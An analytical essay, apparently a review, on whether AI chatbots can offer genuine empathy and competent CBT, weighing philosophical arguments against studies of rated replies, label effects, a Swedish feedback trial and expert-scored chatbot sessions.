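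Tagesson and Stenseke (2024), in *Do you feel like (A)I feel?*, reply that the value of empathy doesn't depend only on what the recipient believes about it. A child, for example, benefits from a parent's empathy without judging whether it is genuine. They also think attitudes to AI will change, and cite an experiment in which people led to believe that an AI had caring motives found it more empathic. The experiment can also be used against their argument, because the researchers changed people's minds by telling them something untrue about the program.

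Perry's argument applies better to friends than to therapists. A friend who listens for an hour gives up free time, while a therapist is paid for the hour and has another patient waiting. But a therapist can still choose how attentively she listens, and patients may well notice.

*A Theoretical Framework of the Processes of Change in Psychotherapy* (Herbener and Damholdt, 2025) makes a related argument that fits therapy more closely. People base their opinion of themselves partly on what others seem to think of them. If the man with the new job confesses how stupid he feels and his therapist responds with respect, he has some evidence against his belief that people look down on him. A kind reply from a chatbot doesn't show him what any person thinks of him. Herbener and Damholdt use the term "genuineness gap" for the mismatch between a chatbot's friendly behaviour and the user's awareness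 of what it is. They present this as a hypothesis and acknowledge that people vary in how far they attribute a mind to a chatbot. It suggests that a chatbot might help the man plan a lunch with colleagues, but that he would have to spend time with them to get evidence of what they think of him.

### The case for simulated empathy

In *In praise of empathic AI* (2024), Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues discuss how AI's expressions of empathy make people feel, and leave aside whether AI really empathises. They argue that if more people feel heard and cared for, that is a benefit whatever produces it. They add that human empathy has serious faults. People tire of it, avoid extending it to strangers, favour their own ethnic or religious group, and bend rules for those they feel sorry for. When Inzlicht and colleagues tried prompts modelled on classic psychology experiments, ChatGPT showed none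 of these faults.

Those were the researchers' own informal tests of one general-purpose chatbot, and a few prompts can't establish that it treats everyone alike. Like Frances, Inzlicht and colleagues worry that constant validation can do harm and may make friends seem cold by comparison. They add that people who leave comforting others to AI may become worse at it themselves.

Defenders can also point out that a human therapist seeing her seventh patient of the day may say "that sounds really painful" out of training and habit while feeling mostly tired. Few people would say that she had stopped doing therapy, or that the patient could not have gained from the remark. So therapy can't require the therapist to feel sympathy every time she expresses it.

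Critics can accept this and still see a difference between the tired therapist and a chatbot. The therapist can feel for her patient, probably did last week, and would be alarmed if he said something worrying. He is right to believe that she cares about him in general, even if she isn't feeling much at that moment. The University of Leicester's *AI is beating doctors at empathy* also objects to treating exhausted clinicians as the standard. It blames health systems that prevent staff from behaving humanely, and calls for less paperwork and longer consultations.

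Another defence is to compare chatbots with self-help tools such as CBT workbooks, which nobody expects to have empathy, rather than with therapists. The philosophers J. P. Grodniewicz and Mateusz Hohol classify therapy chatbots as artefacts that help people think and change how they feel, which puts them closer to a diary or a favourite piece of music than to a clinician. Jana Sedlakova and Manuel Trachsel, who work on the ethics of AI in psychotherapy, argue that a chatbot can't be an equal partner in conversation and that developers should restrict it to specific functions.

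Even Montemayor and colleagues would accept a "smart journal" that gives people feedback on their emotions and perhaps some CBT exercises, as long as nobody calls it empathy. They don't expect it to give patients the benefits of feeling that someone is worried about them.

Treating chatbots as tools answers most of the objections, but only for chatbots that behave like tools. A workbook, for example, doesn't tell its reader that it is proud of her. A company that defends its chatbot as a tool but instructs it to talk like a devoted friend is relying on the comparison with a human that it claims to reject.

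### Whether simulated empathy deceives

When a chatbot writes "I'm so sorry you're going through this", it falsely implies that someone is sorry. If the user feels better only because she half believes this, the chatbot has helped by misleading her. Many people think that deceiving a vulnerable person is disrespectful even when it does her good. Thornton compares such comfort to a placebo, which may relieve symptoms without an active drug, and argues that clear benefits might not be enough to justify using AI for empathy.

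Inzlicht and colleagues agree that hiding the source of the empathy would be dishonest and manipulative, but think that people can benefit from empathy they know is simulated. Viewers grow fond of television characters without believing they exist, and some users of the companion chatbot Replika regard it as a boyfriend or girlfriend. The comparison with television is imperfect, since viewers don't ask characters for advice about their own lives. The attachment of Replika users also doesn't show that they keep in mind that it is a program while they are talking to it. In its conversations with Inzlicht and colleagues, ChatGPT said that it could not share feelings as humans do, but also used words suggesting that it did.

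Disclosure solves the problem if users feel just as supported once they fully understand that no one is there, because the chatbot has then not deceived them in any way that matters. But if the comfort disappears, an honest chatbot can't provide it. *AI-Generated Empathy* (2026) reports that people rate the same text as less empathic when they think AI wrote it, which suggests that at least some of the comfort would be lost.

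Developers can reduce the problem by having the chatbot say "That sounds exhausting", which describes the user's situation, instead of "my heart aches for you", which falsely claims a feeling. Montemayor and colleagues also worry that calling these programs empathic could make it easier for health systems to cut human care, and that patients may gradually stop expecting sympathy from a person. Careful wording and disclosure don't remove this risk, because the harm can occur even if no individual user is fooled.

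### What studies of human therapy show

Arguments about what patients need should be tested against evidence about which therapy works. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, combined results from 82 samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between the therapist's empathy and how well clients did. A correlation of 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one. Flückiger, Del Re and colleagues (2018), in *The Alliance in Adult Psychotherapy*, found almost the same figure, 0.278, for the therapeutic alliance in 295 studies with more than 30,000 patients. In a separate set of 23 samples of patients treated by internet, email, video or phone, the correlation was 0.275.

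Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other:

0.28² = 0.078, or about 8%

About 92% of the differences in outcome between patients are therefore associated with other factors, such as the severity of their illness, events in their lives and errors in the questionnaires. Still, 8% is not trivial. If both measures follow a bell curve, about 59 in every 100 patients whose therapists score above the midpoint for empathy would have a better than typical outcome, compared with 41 in 100 of the rest. The 8% for empathy and the similar figure for alliance can't be added to make 16%, because empathy and alliance overlap. *Therapeutic alliance, empathy, and genuineness in individual adult psychotherapy* (2018) found that patients who perceive more empathy also report a stronger alliance.

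The correlation between alliance and outcome could arise because patients who are already improving feel warmly towards their therapists. Flückiger and colleagues checked this in 66 studies that also reported figures adjusted for factors such as initial severity and early improvement. The adjustment lowered the correlation only from 0.25 to 0.22. Other studies have followed patients session by session and found that changes in the alliance come before changes in symptoms. *The reciprocal relationship between alliance and early treatment symptoms* (2022) cites an estimate that alliance measured early in treatment, when patients have had less time to improve, accounts for 5% of the variation in outcome. So improvement is probably not the whole explanation. But researchers can adjust only for what they have measured, and an unmeasured trait, such as being trusting, might lead a patient both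 to like her therapist and to recover quickly.

A more basic difficulty with using these figures against chatbots is that no study in either analysis recorded what therapists felt. The questionnaires measure impressions, with items such as "I believe my therapist is genuinely concerned for my welfare". Elliott and colleagues found that ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists predicted outcomes better than tests of how accurately therapists understood their clients. If the patient's impression is what matters, the therapist may not need to feel anything. But the questionnaire item describes an impression of genuine concern, and a user who knows how chatbots work has good reason not to form it.

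Sympathetic phrases do not seem to be enough either. An empathic reflection is a remark that restates what a client has expressed, such as "you felt invisible in that meeting". ELIZA produced crude reflections by swapping pronouns, and LLMs produce fluent ones. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2023), in *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective*, found virtually no relation in 43 samples between therapists' use of reflections and the success of therapy. They think timing and adjusting to the client's reaction matter. Therapists might also use more reflections with clients who are struggling, which would hide a real benefit. Even so, these results give developers little reason to begin every reply with a reflection.

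All these studies compare more empathic therapists with less empathic ones, so they can't show what happens without a human therapist. Rubin and colleagues describe a study that comes closer, in which patients used an internet treatment program with some support from a therapist. Patients' relationship with the program predicted how much their symptoms improved, while their relationship with the therapist predicted whether they kept going with the treatment. If other studies confirm this, a chatbot could deliver useful exercises but still lose the patients who need a person to persuade them to continue.

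Patients probably differ in how much they need from a therapist besides technique. Rubin and colleagues suggest that chatbots will suit people who want practical ways to cope, and disappoint those who want someone to care about them. They note that people mainly call crisis lines to have someone to talk to. *What Is Required for Empathic AI?* (2024) goes further and treats therapy in general as a setting in which patients must feel truly cared for. Both large analyses found that the link between empathy and outcome held across different schools of therapy, which counts against the idea that CBT, with its worksheets and homework, needs empathy less than therapies centred on the relationship. A patient who asks for techniques may also turn out to need company, or may practise them only for someone she likes.

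Experiments could settle more than further correlational studies. Flückiger and colleagues point out that researchers can't ethically assign patients to a therapist told to form a poor alliance. Chatbots make part of that experiment possible. Researchers could give two groups the same CBT exercises through the same LLM, instructing one version to express sympathy and the other to be polite and plain. If the sympathetic version worked better, that would show that the words themselves have some effect, since neither version feels anything. To find out whether patients also need to believe that a person cares about them, researchers would have to keep the words the same and vary who patients think wrote them.

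## Whether patients feel understood by a chatbot

Patients can report whether a program seems to understand them, regardless of what it feels. Most researchers have asked an easier question, which is how empathic a single written reply sounds. Others keep the words the same and change who readers think wrote them, and a team in Stockholm has now done this with patients in treatment.

### Blind ratings of single replies

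This line of research began with a study of medicine rather than therapy. In 2023, John Ayers and colleagues had ChatGPT answer 195 questions from the public that doctors had already answered on a Reddit forum. Clinicians who didn't know the source rated 45.1% of ChatGPT's answers as empathetic, compared with 4.6% of the doctors', according to *Impact of Large Language Model–Based AI Tools on Physician-Patient Communication*. Quartz reports that the median length of the doctors' answers was 52 words, compared with 211 for ChatGPT's.

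Many similar studies followed. Howcroft, Bennett-Weston and colleagues (2025), in *AI chatbots versus human healthcare professionals*, pooled 13 of them from 2023 and 2024, all using the now outdated GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. The chatbots were rated more empathic, with a standardised effect size of 0.87. At that size, a randomly chosen chatbot reply has a 73% chance of seeming more empathic than a randomly chosen human one. Results varied a great deal, and doctors were rated higher in two studies of skin complaints. Only one study in the review compared a chatbot with licensed mental health professionals. Its raters, a psychology undergraduate and an intern, scored GPT-4 higher by 0.6 points on a five-point scale.

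Hatch, Goodman and colleagues (2025), in *When ELIZA meets therapists*, gave the human writers a better chance. Thirteen experts, most of them psychologists, wrote replies to short scenes from couple therapy, knowing they were competing with a machine. Other experts in the group then picked the best reply to each of 18 scenes. GPT-4's instructions defined the qualities readers would score, and the research team also picked the best of its replies. The 830 readers could barely tell the two apart. They correctly identified 56% of the experts' replies and 51% of GPT-4's, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

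On a scale from 5 to 35, these readers rated GPT-4's replies 27.7 on average and the experts' 26.1. Hatch and colleagues report this as a standardised effect size of 1.63, which would be very large. But a gap of 1.6 points gives that figure only if the standard deviation is about one point, and readers' opinions of a therapist's reply surely vary more than that. The safer conclusion is that GPT-4 had a small advantage.

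A more recent study comes closer to real therapy. Kamber, Brogna and colleagues (2026), in *Mind Companion*, tested a purpose-built program that runs on GPT-5.2 and looks up passages from therapy manuals before it replies. They compared its replies with therapists' replies in transcripts of real sessions of acceptance and commitment therapy, a form of CBT that teaches people to accept painful thoughts while acting on what they value. Eleven raters, ten of them licensed therapists or psychiatrists, each read ten moments from these sessions and scored both replies without knowing which was the therapist's. On a scale from 1 to 7, the program averaged 5.30 and the therapists 3.52. The gap was widest for collaboration, meaning how far the reply treated the patient as a partner (5.41 against 3.28).

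Bergner, Winder and Hildebrand (2026), in *Empathy on Demand*, asked 431 people to imagine receiving abuse online, such as "You're an idiot", and then read supportive replies. Participants rated GPT-4o, used as a general-purpose assistant, at 5.25 for validating their feelings, compared with 4.38 for laypeople and 4.07 for mental health professionals. It is surprising that professionals scored lower than laypeople, and the most likely explanation is that writing a few lines of advice to a stranger in a survey doesn't use much of their training.

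### Why chatbots' replies score well

The length of the chatbots' replies may explain their advantage. Across the 320 moments that Kamber and colleagues took from therapy sessions, GPT-5.2 wrote an average of 84 words and the therapists 30. GPT-4's replies to the couple-therapy scenes were nearly twice as long as the experts'. In one of the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, ChatGPT's advantage over plastic surgeons and their colleagues was no longer statistically significant when its answers were brief.

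But length can't be the whole explanation. Gueorguieva, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses*, paid people with a background in psychology to answer 101 Reddit posts from people seeking support. The human replies averaged 234 words, the same as GPT-4 Turbo's and much longer than those of two other models. Readers still rated the replies from all three models as more empathic, at about 4.2 points against 3.7 for the human replies.

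Gueorguieva and colleagues then sorted each reply's contents into ten tactics, such as paraphrasing, validating a feeling, giving advice and asking a question. The LLMs mostly followed one sequence. If the man with the new job wrote that he had been eating lunch in his car, an LLM would typically restate this, tell him that anyone would feel left out, and suggest inviting a colleague for coffee. A longer version of this sequence fitted 83% to 90% of the LLM replies in one sample and 60% to 83% in another. People's replies varied much more. None of the three models described an experience of its own, whereas 17% of the paid writers did. The models asked questions in at most 11% of their replies.

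In *What is Artificial Intelligence (AI) "Empathy"?*, Ruben, Blanch-Hartigan and Hall (2025) used trained coders to examine 65 of the pairs of answers from Ayers's study. ChatGPT's answers contained more validation, reassurance and non-judgemental language, and the doctors' answers seemed far more rushed. Perhaps the doctors were in a hurry, since they were answering strangers without pay.

People may also care more than their writing shows. In *Practicing with language models cultivates human empathic communication* (Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues, 2026), 968 participants tried to comfort an LLM that described realistic troubles. They reported feeling empathy but regularly failed to express it, and they improved when another LLM coached them. A blind rating therefore measures how well someone expresses empathy. LLMs do this very well, and most people, including many professionals, do it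 less well than they could.

### When readers know who wrote the reply

Outside an experiment, patients usually know whether they are talking to a program. *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (Rubin, Li and colleagues, 2025) reports nine experiments, with 6,282 people, on how much this matters. Participants described an emotional situation from their own lives and received a reply written by an LLM, but the researchers told some of them that a person had written it. Those participants found the replies more empathic and supportive, and felt better after reading them. Participants who suspected that the supposed human had used AI gave lower ratings.

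In the first experiment, the label had a fairly small effect (0.34). In *Replication of Study 1a by Rubin et al. (2025, Nature Human Behaviour)*, Zhao (2025) repeated the experiment with a newer model and 272 people and found an effect of 0.47. The label clearly affected whether people thought the writer shared their feelings and cared about them. It had less effect, and possibly none, on whether they felt understood. Rubin and colleagues likewise found the largest effects for replies that stressed shared feeling and care. This is plausible, because people can believe that a program understood their words without believing that it feels sorry for them.

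Ruben and colleagues varied both the label on an answer and its words, so they could compare how much each mattered. Each of their 1,454 participants read one medical question and one answer, imagined being the patient, and rated the answer's empathy from 1 to 5.

| | Told it was a chatbot | Told it was a doctor |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT wrote it | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| A doctor wrote it | 2.33 | 2.58 |

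Reading down each column gives the effect of the words, and reading along each row gives the effect of the label:

effect of the words = [(3.30 − 2.33) + (3.65 − 2.58)] ÷ 2 = 1.02

effect of the label = [(3.65 − 3.30) + (2.58 − 2.33)] ÷ 2 = 0.30

The text of an answer affected its rating more than three times as much as the label saying who wrote it. When people knew who had written each answer, they still rated ChatGPT's higher (3.30) than the doctors' (2.58).

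A study of therapy transcripts found the opposite. In the *Journal of Technology in Behavioral Science*, Samridhi Pareek and Gagan Jain asked 84 graduate students of clinical psychology to rate three excerpts from real therapy sessions and three written by a customised version of ChatGPT. *AI therapy is rated higher for empathy until people learn a machine* (Dolan, 2026) describes the study's three phases. In the first, the transcripts had no labels, and the students preferred the AI's. In the second, the researchers swapped the labels, and the students preferred the AI's transcripts, which they believed were human. In the third, the students learned which transcripts were really human and rated those higher for empathy, professionalism and factual correctness.

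That last result shows how much a label can influence people's judgements, since factual correctness doesn't depend on who is speaking. But six transcripts is a very small sample, and the students were training for a job that AI might take over. They also gave their final ratings after learning that the researchers had misled them, which may have inclined them to favour the humans.

In a third study, *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans*, people who received correctly labelled replies felt equally heard by AI and by humans. Across the three studies, correctly labelled chatbot replies have therefore done better than, as well as and worse than human ones. The studies used different readers and different kinds of human reply, from hurried forum answers to excerpts from real therapy, so no general figure for "AI versus human empathy" can be right for all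 of them.

Hatch and colleagues also found that readers gave much higher scores to replies they thought a therapist had written. This is weaker evidence of a label effect because the readers were guessing who wrote each reply, and some may have decided that a reply was human because they liked it.

People also tend to choose a human when they can. Rubin and colleagues' participants consistently did so when they wanted emotional engagement, and *AI-Generated Empathy* reports that the preference persists even when human empathy means a wait. *People choose to receive human empathy despite rating AI empathy higher* points out that most researchers assign people to a source of empathy instead of letting them choose. High ratings are of little use if the people who gave them would rather talk to a human. But waiting in an experiment is very different from spending four months on a waiting list,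 so the preference may not hold for patients.

### What a rating of one reply leaves out

The Mind Companion study's own results give good reason to distrust its scores. The therapists' replies came from sessions linked to a study in which the treatment had worked very well. Yet the professionals rated these replies at about the middle of the scale, and judged only 38% of them to be consistent with the therapy that the therapists were delivering. Either the therapists succeeded despite poor replies, or people can't recognise good therapy from one reply at a time. Kamber and colleagues favour the second explanation. A therapist who says "and then?" and leans forward may be doing exactly what the patient needs, but only the two words appear in the written reply. The program also had an advantage it would lack in practice, because a human therapist had conducted the conversation leading up to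 each of its replies.

The design of these studies can exclude good therapeutic responses. Ruben and colleagues left out answers that asked the patient for more information, because they implied that the conversation would continue. Kamber and colleagues dropped the therapists' shortest remarks. Therapists spend much of an assessment asking questions, and the best response to a vague message is often to ask what the person means.

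Readers also can't tell whether a reply is right about the person. If the man says he shouted at his sister, "you must feel so guilty" sounds perceptive to a reader, but he would know it was wrong if he felt mostly relieved. In all the studies that Howcroft and colleagues reviewed, the raters had not asked the question themselves. Participants in Rubin and colleagues' experiments described their own experiences, which makes their ratings more informative, but they received a brief reply about one event and then left.

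Repetition is another problem that a single reply can't reveal. Someone may find a paraphrase followed by a validation warm the first time, but start to skip it after getting the same sequence forty times in a month. *AI generates well-liked but templatic empathic responses* shows that this sequence occurs in AI replies, but nobody in that study received it repeatedly over a long period.

People who have talked to a chatbot about their own stress vary more in their reactions than the averages suggest. In *User Perceptions of a Large Language Model–Based Chatbot for Cognitive Reappraisal*, one participant called a message "kind" despite knowing it was automated, and another wrote that "the whole mimicking empathy is annoying". Some were uncomfortable simply because they were not talking to a real person.

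Above all, ratings don't measure whether patients get better. The research on empathic reflections suggests that therapists can use more sympathetic phrases without getting better results. Researchers have to follow patients through treatment to learn whether results depend on who writes the words, or on who patients think writes them.

### The Stockholm trial

Hlynsson, Andersson and Carlbring (2026), in *AI-generated vs. human therapist feedback in internet-based CBT for social anxiety disorder*, tested whether an LLM could write the feedback that therapists usually give patients in online CBT. The participants were 263 Swedish adults with social anxiety disorder, an intense fear of being judged by others. In the nine-week course, they read a module each week, practised facing situations they feared, and sent in written homework. A therapist on such a course usually spends about 20 minutes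 a week writing feedback for each patient.

The researchers randomly assigned participants to six groups. Four groups received feedback, and the researchers told half of the participants in these groups the truth about its source and misled the other half.

| Who wrote the feedback | What participants were told | Participants | Later guess (0 = certainly AI, 100 = certainly human) |
|---|---|---|---|
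| AI | AI | 44 | 22 |
| AI | Human | 44 | 35 |
| Human | Human | 45 | 58 |
| Human | AI | 43 | 30 |
| Nobody (self-help) | No feedback | 44 | – |
| Nobody (waiting list) | No treatment yet | 43 | – |

The AI was an OpenAI model, GPT-5.1 for all but the first weeks, instructed to match the style and content of a human therapist's feedback. A licensed psychologist checked every message before it was sent and never changed one. The human feedback it was compared with came from three licensed psychologists and ten psychology students in their final semester of clinical training.

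The main measure was the Social Phobia Inventory, a questionnaire scored from 0 to 68, with higher scores meaning worse anxiety. Participants began at about 40. After nine weeks, those in the five treatment groups scored 13.6 points lower than those on the waiting list, a very large effect (effect size 1.23).

The researchers then tested whether AI feedback was non-inferior to human feedback. They had set the margin at 0.30 standard deviations, and the standard deviation at the start was 11.07 points:

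margin = 0.30 × 11.07 = 3.32 points

At the end, participants with AI feedback scored 1.15 points worse than those with human feedback. The 95% confidence interval, the range of plausible values, ran from 3.62 points better to 5.91 points worse. The trial did not show that AI feedback was non-inferior, because the interval extends well past the non-inferiority margin, or that it was worse, because the interval includes zero.

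Two further analyses leave the question open. The first included only the 96 people in the feedback groups who completed the final questionnaire, and found AI feedback 3.12 points worse, close to the 3.32-point margin. Hlynsson and colleagues trust this figure less because people who stay to the end may differ from those who leave. The second estimated a 79% probability that the true difference is within 3.32 points in either direction, a 17% probability that AI feedback is worse by more than that, and a 4% probability that it is better by more than that.

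The trial was too small for its purpose. The researchers planned to recruit 480 people but stopped early at 263, and only about half of those assigned to feedback provided final scores. With a difference of 1.15 points, the result could pass the trial's test only if the interval extended no more than 2.17 points on either side, but it extended 4.77. Narrowing it enough would have required nearly five times as many people, so even 480 would have been too few with the same difference and dropout.

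Telling participants that the feedback came from an AI rather than a human made no detectable difference. Those told it came from an AI ended up 0.73 points better off, with an interval from 5.52 points better to 4.06 points worse. Participants also filled in a six-item questionnaire on the therapeutic alliance each week. The real source, the stated source and whether the two matched had no detectable effect on their scores.

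People had expected to care whether feedback came from a human or an AI. Before the trial, 349 applicants rated how credible the treatment would seem with each kind of feedback. The human version averaged 35 points and the AI version 30, and 74% rated the human version higher. Hlynsson and colleagues suggest that the barrier to AI feedback may lie more in people's expectations than in its results.

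They may be right, but the last column of the table suggests another explanation. All participants had agreed beforehand that the researchers might mislead them, and many seem to have stayed suspicious. Those who received AI feedback under a human label guessed 35 on average on a 100-point scale, closer to AI than to human. The label moved people's guesses by 20 points, and few were sure whether a person or an AI had written the feedback. So the trial compared people who strongly suspected an AI with people who suspected one somewhat less. It couldn't show what happens when a patient is convinced that a person cares about them and then learns otherwise. Participants also guessed at the end, when they already knew how well the treatment had gone.

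More fundamentally, the trial did not show that feedback helped. The self-help group did the same course without any feedback and finished about a point better off than the groups that had it, a difference well within chance. This comparison was shaky, because only 20 of the 44 people in the self-help group gave final scores, and other research has found that human support adds a little to online treatment. But if feedback adds nothing to this course, AI and human feedback will produce equal results however bad either of them is. Without evidence that the feedback helped, the trial can't show that an AI does a therapist's job.

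The result also applies only to a narrow kind of work, in which participants received a written message about once a week and never held a conversation with the AI. The trial excluded people at significant risk of suicide or with severe depression. The psychologist checking the messages changed nothing, so participants read exactly what the model wrote. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that the check is unnecessary, since a dangerous message might turn up once in several thousand. Advertisements that mentioned AI may have put off the people who would have minded it most. The researchers registered the trial publicly only in April 2026, as it was ending, and Carlbring has received fees from OpenAI.

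Even so, it is the best test so far of whether patients in treatment need to believe that a person is writing to them. It gives no sign that they do when they receive weekly comments on CBT homework. This may not hold for a patient discussing a bereavement in a live conversation.

### What an alliance with software means

Participants in the Stockholm trial, including those who knew their feedback came from AI, reported a therapeutic alliance that grew over the weeks. Developers often cite such scores as evidence that people form a therapeutic relationship with a program. Whether people do so depends on which part of the alliance is meant.

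It is easy to understand how a user could agree with a program on goals and tasks. She can think its exercises suit her problem and serve her goals, as she might think of a good workbook. This kind of agreement may be useful in itself. Hlynsson and colleagues cite a study of a rule-based chatbot app for people with cancer, in which users who felt more in agreement with the app about goals and tasks later reported less distress.

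The bond is harder to interpret because users can reach the same total score for different reasons. A user who ticks "agree" when asked whether the app cares about her may believe that it has feelings, or she may be thinking of the people who designed it. Or she may just like the app and rate every item higher, as raters of human therapists do.

In the Stockholm trial, some participants rated their relationship with a human therapist who had never written to them, while others rated their relationship with what they knew was an AI. The two groups gave similar scores, but that may be because everyone worked through the same nine modules, which would shape their views on goals and tasks regardless of who wrote the feedback.

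In a small Woebot experiment, users reported a similar bond with the chatbot whether or not it used generative AI, although the generative version identified their problems far more reliably. If bond scores mainly measured how well people felt understood, the generative version should have scored higher, which is another reason to interpret these scores cautiously.

Dropout also inflates the scores, because people who find a chatbot cold or irritating tend to stop using it and so stop filling in questionnaires about it. Some developers have compared the remaining users' average with published figures for patients in clinics, who are a much more mixed group than the enthusiasts who keep using a chatbot. The same caution applies to the alliance scores from the Therabot trial.

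The alliance with a therapist seems to help people recover, and an alliance with software would deserve the name if it did the same. Hlynsson and colleagues looked for this effect in 86 participants with complete records. Those who reported a stronger alliance in one phase of the treatment had slightly less anxiety in the next, while anxiety did not predict later alliance. As the researchers acknowledge, this association would not be statistically significant after correction for the number of tests they ran. It also came from comparing different people, so an unmeasured trait such as trust could explain it, as it could in studies of human therapy. The researchers tried to model changes within each person but had too few participants.

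## How well chatbots apply therapy techniques and fit them to the person

A patient can feel understood and still get the wrong treatment. The therapist also has to choose a technique, apply it competently and change the approach if it doesn't suit the person. Critics object that chatbots give everyone much the same treatment, however warm the wording.

### What therapists and chatbots know about a patient

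Personalisation means changing the content, method or pace of treatment to suit the individual. *Personalization strategies in digital mental health interventions* (2023) reviewed 94 digital programmes for adults with depression, and counted a programme as personalised only if its designers had deliberately varied the treatment between individuals. Programmes could vary the content, the order of the modules or the amount of human guidance, and the user, a clinician or an algorithm could make the choice. A chatbot that mentions a user's quarrel with her sister has personalised its wording, but by this definition it has personalised the treatment only if it would have given different help to someone with a different history.

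The therapist of the man with the new job has a lot of information about him. She knows from the assessment whether he has been depressed before and what helped. In her formulation, his low mood stems from an old belief that he isn't bright, so she suggests that he speak up in one meeting and see how people react. If his PHQ-9 score hasn't moved from its initial 15 by week five, she should try something else. *Precision Mental Health and Data-Informed Decision Support in Psychological Therapy* describes how researchers are building such data into treatment decisions, because a therapy that works well on average still fails some patients. She can also hear his voice go flat and see him look at the floor.

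A text chatbot has only its instructions, the conversation and any stored notes to work from. The instructions are usually the same for every user, and the notes may not include what an assessor would have asked about.

Developers can narrow this gap by having the chatbot take a history, keep a formulation on file and ask for a PHQ-9 score each week. A chatbot that accepts speech could also pick up something of the user's tone, and a program can keep a word-for-word record of every session, which few therapists have. But developers have to add these features, and most people use general-purpose chatbots, which were not designed to deliver a course of treatment.

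Tests of clinical reasoning can make the task look easier than it is. *AI meets psychology*, for example, asked seven LLMs to formulate the problem and plan treatment in three clinical cases, and five clinical psychologists judged the answers. The models were given facts that someone else had collected, but in a real conversation a chatbot has to find them out by asking.

### Two people who can't sleep

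One of the artificial users in *Large Language Model–Based Behavioral Activation Chatbot for Young People With Depression* is Kira, a 29-year-old who has lost her job as a paralegal. She lies awake for hours and often gets up at four or five in the morning. She has no appetite, believes she has driven all her friends away and sometimes thinks about ending her life.

A hypothetical teacher, Tom, began to sleep badly during a stressful month of exams. The exams are over, but he naps after work, goes to bed at nine to catch up on sleep, and then lies watching the clock and dreading the next day's lessons. Kira and Tom both type, "I can't sleep. I lie awake for hours every night."

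A generic reply would sympathise, recommend a regular bedtime with no coffee or screens, and offer a breathing exercise. This is reasonable advice, but it doesn't address either person's main problem. Tom's naps and long hours in bed are probably keeping his insomnia going. A CBT therapist would have him record his sleep for a week or two, then ask him to give up the naps and go to bed later, so that he is sleepy when he gets there. He is unlikely to think of this plan himself, and it would make him more tired at first.

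Kira's therapist would first ask about suicide. Then she would probably work on Kira's daily routine, since Kira has no job, eats few meals and sees no friends, and treat the sleep problem as part of the depression. A chatbot that sent Kira five sleep tips would have missed an emergency.

A few questions would distinguish Tom from Kira, such as when they go to bed, what they do all day and what they think about at four in the morning. An LLM can easily ask these questions, but it also has to use the answers. In the behavioural activation study, one artificial user proposed an evening nap as an activity, and the chatbot accepted it without checking whether it was suitable. A nap would make Tom sleep worse that night, and it could be another way for Kira to withdraw from the day.

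### Whole sessions scored by experts

In *Exploring the therapeutic competencies of large language models*, Arthur Herbener, Malene Damholdt and colleagues tested complete sessions with real people. They recruited 65 university students with mild to moderate distress, such as perfectionism or anxiety about presentations, and excluded anyone with a diagnosed disorder. Each student talked to a purpose-built CBT chatbot for half an hour, exchanging 49 messages on average. A second model tracked the conversation and the time, and steered the chatbot through getting acquainted, understanding the problem, applying a technique and closing the session.

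Trained graduate students then scored the transcripts on the 66-point scale used for human CBT therapists. *Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026) reports that the chatbot reached the conventional pass mark of 40 in 30 of the 65 sessions. Its adjusted average was 38.1, compared with 40.3 for the human therapists in 18 earlier studies. The chatbot did better than the therapists on general skills such as empathy and collaboration, but worse on skills specific to CBT, including identifying a person's key beliefs, helping them reach their own conclusions and adapting a technique to them.

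A preprint of the same study breaks the comparison down by the quality of the human studies. The chatbot scored 0.30 standard deviations below the therapists overall, but only 0.08 below those in the six best studies and 0.52 above those in five medium-quality studies. The overall shortfall must therefore come mainly from the remaining studies, which were presumably the weakest.

This is a respectable result for the chatbot, but it doesn't establish that the chatbot and the therapists are equally competent. The therapists in the earlier studies had different raters and different patients, often with more serious problems. The students who scored the chatbot also knew they were rating a chatbot. Herbener told Dolan that the variation between sessions surprised the team. Some of it must be disagreement between raters, but a service that passes in fewer than half its sessions would need a way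 to identify the sessions that fail.

An older comparison clearly favoured the therapist. Psychiatric News' *Human Therapist Outperforms AI at Delivering CBT* (2025) describes how Sebastian Acevedo and colleagues had a psychiatrist and ChatGPT-3.5 each conduct a 45-minute typed session with a role-playing patient. Seventy-five mental health professionals and trainees, who did not know that AI was involved, then rated the two transcripts. Of the raters, 43% considered the psychiatrist very skilful, compared with 16% for ChatGPT. For understanding how the patient saw things, the figures were 36% and 19%. ChatGPT was also more likely to ask too few questions or fail to follow up an answer.

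The American Psychiatric Association's *New Research Human vs ChatGPT Therapists* reports the researchers' conclusion that chatbots such as ChatGPT should only supplement human therapy. That conclusion is too broad for the evidence, because the study had only one psychiatrist, one patient and one model, which was already out of date when the results appeared. Its 75 raters could establish only that one transcript was better than another. Some of them also remarked that ChatGPT sounded like an AI program, so they may not have judged it as they would a person.

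Behavioural activation ought to suit a chatbot, because it follows a fairly fixed series of steps. The chatbot that Kira talked to ran on GPT-4o. In early tests, its developers found that it strayed from the treatment when the conversation was freer, so they had it work through seven phases in order. It completed all seven in all 48 sessions. Experts gave it an average score of 4.03 on the Quality of Behavioral Activation Scale (Q-BAS), which has 14 items scored from 0 to 6, where 3 is satisfactory.

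The chatbot scored highest for asking about mood (5.42) and planning activities (4.98), where it had exact instructions to follow. It scored lowest for explaining why rewarding activities help (2.92) and for encouraging users to notice how activities affected their mood (3.02). The experts mainly criticised its clinical reasoning. It tended to accept whatever activity, reward or solution the artificial user suggested without asking whether it was feasible or wise.

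The two worst sessions went wrong because the artificial user took control of the conversation. In one, the user asked general questions about motivation and stress, and in the other, the user kept asking, "What if that doesn't help?" The chatbot answered each question and never returned to the treatment. Therapists often hear patients doubt that treatment will help, especially depressed patients, and have to work with that doubt.

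These scores probably overstate the chatbot's skill, because GPT-4o also played the patients and made them very cooperative. The experts rated the patients' difficulty at 1.23 out of 6. One expert said real patients usually begin by saying they don't know any enjoyable activities. Each score also came from a single expert, usually a trainee, and no human therapist delivered the same sessions for comparison. When another therapist rated 18 of the sessions again, agreement on the average score was only moderate (0.55, where 1 would be perfect).

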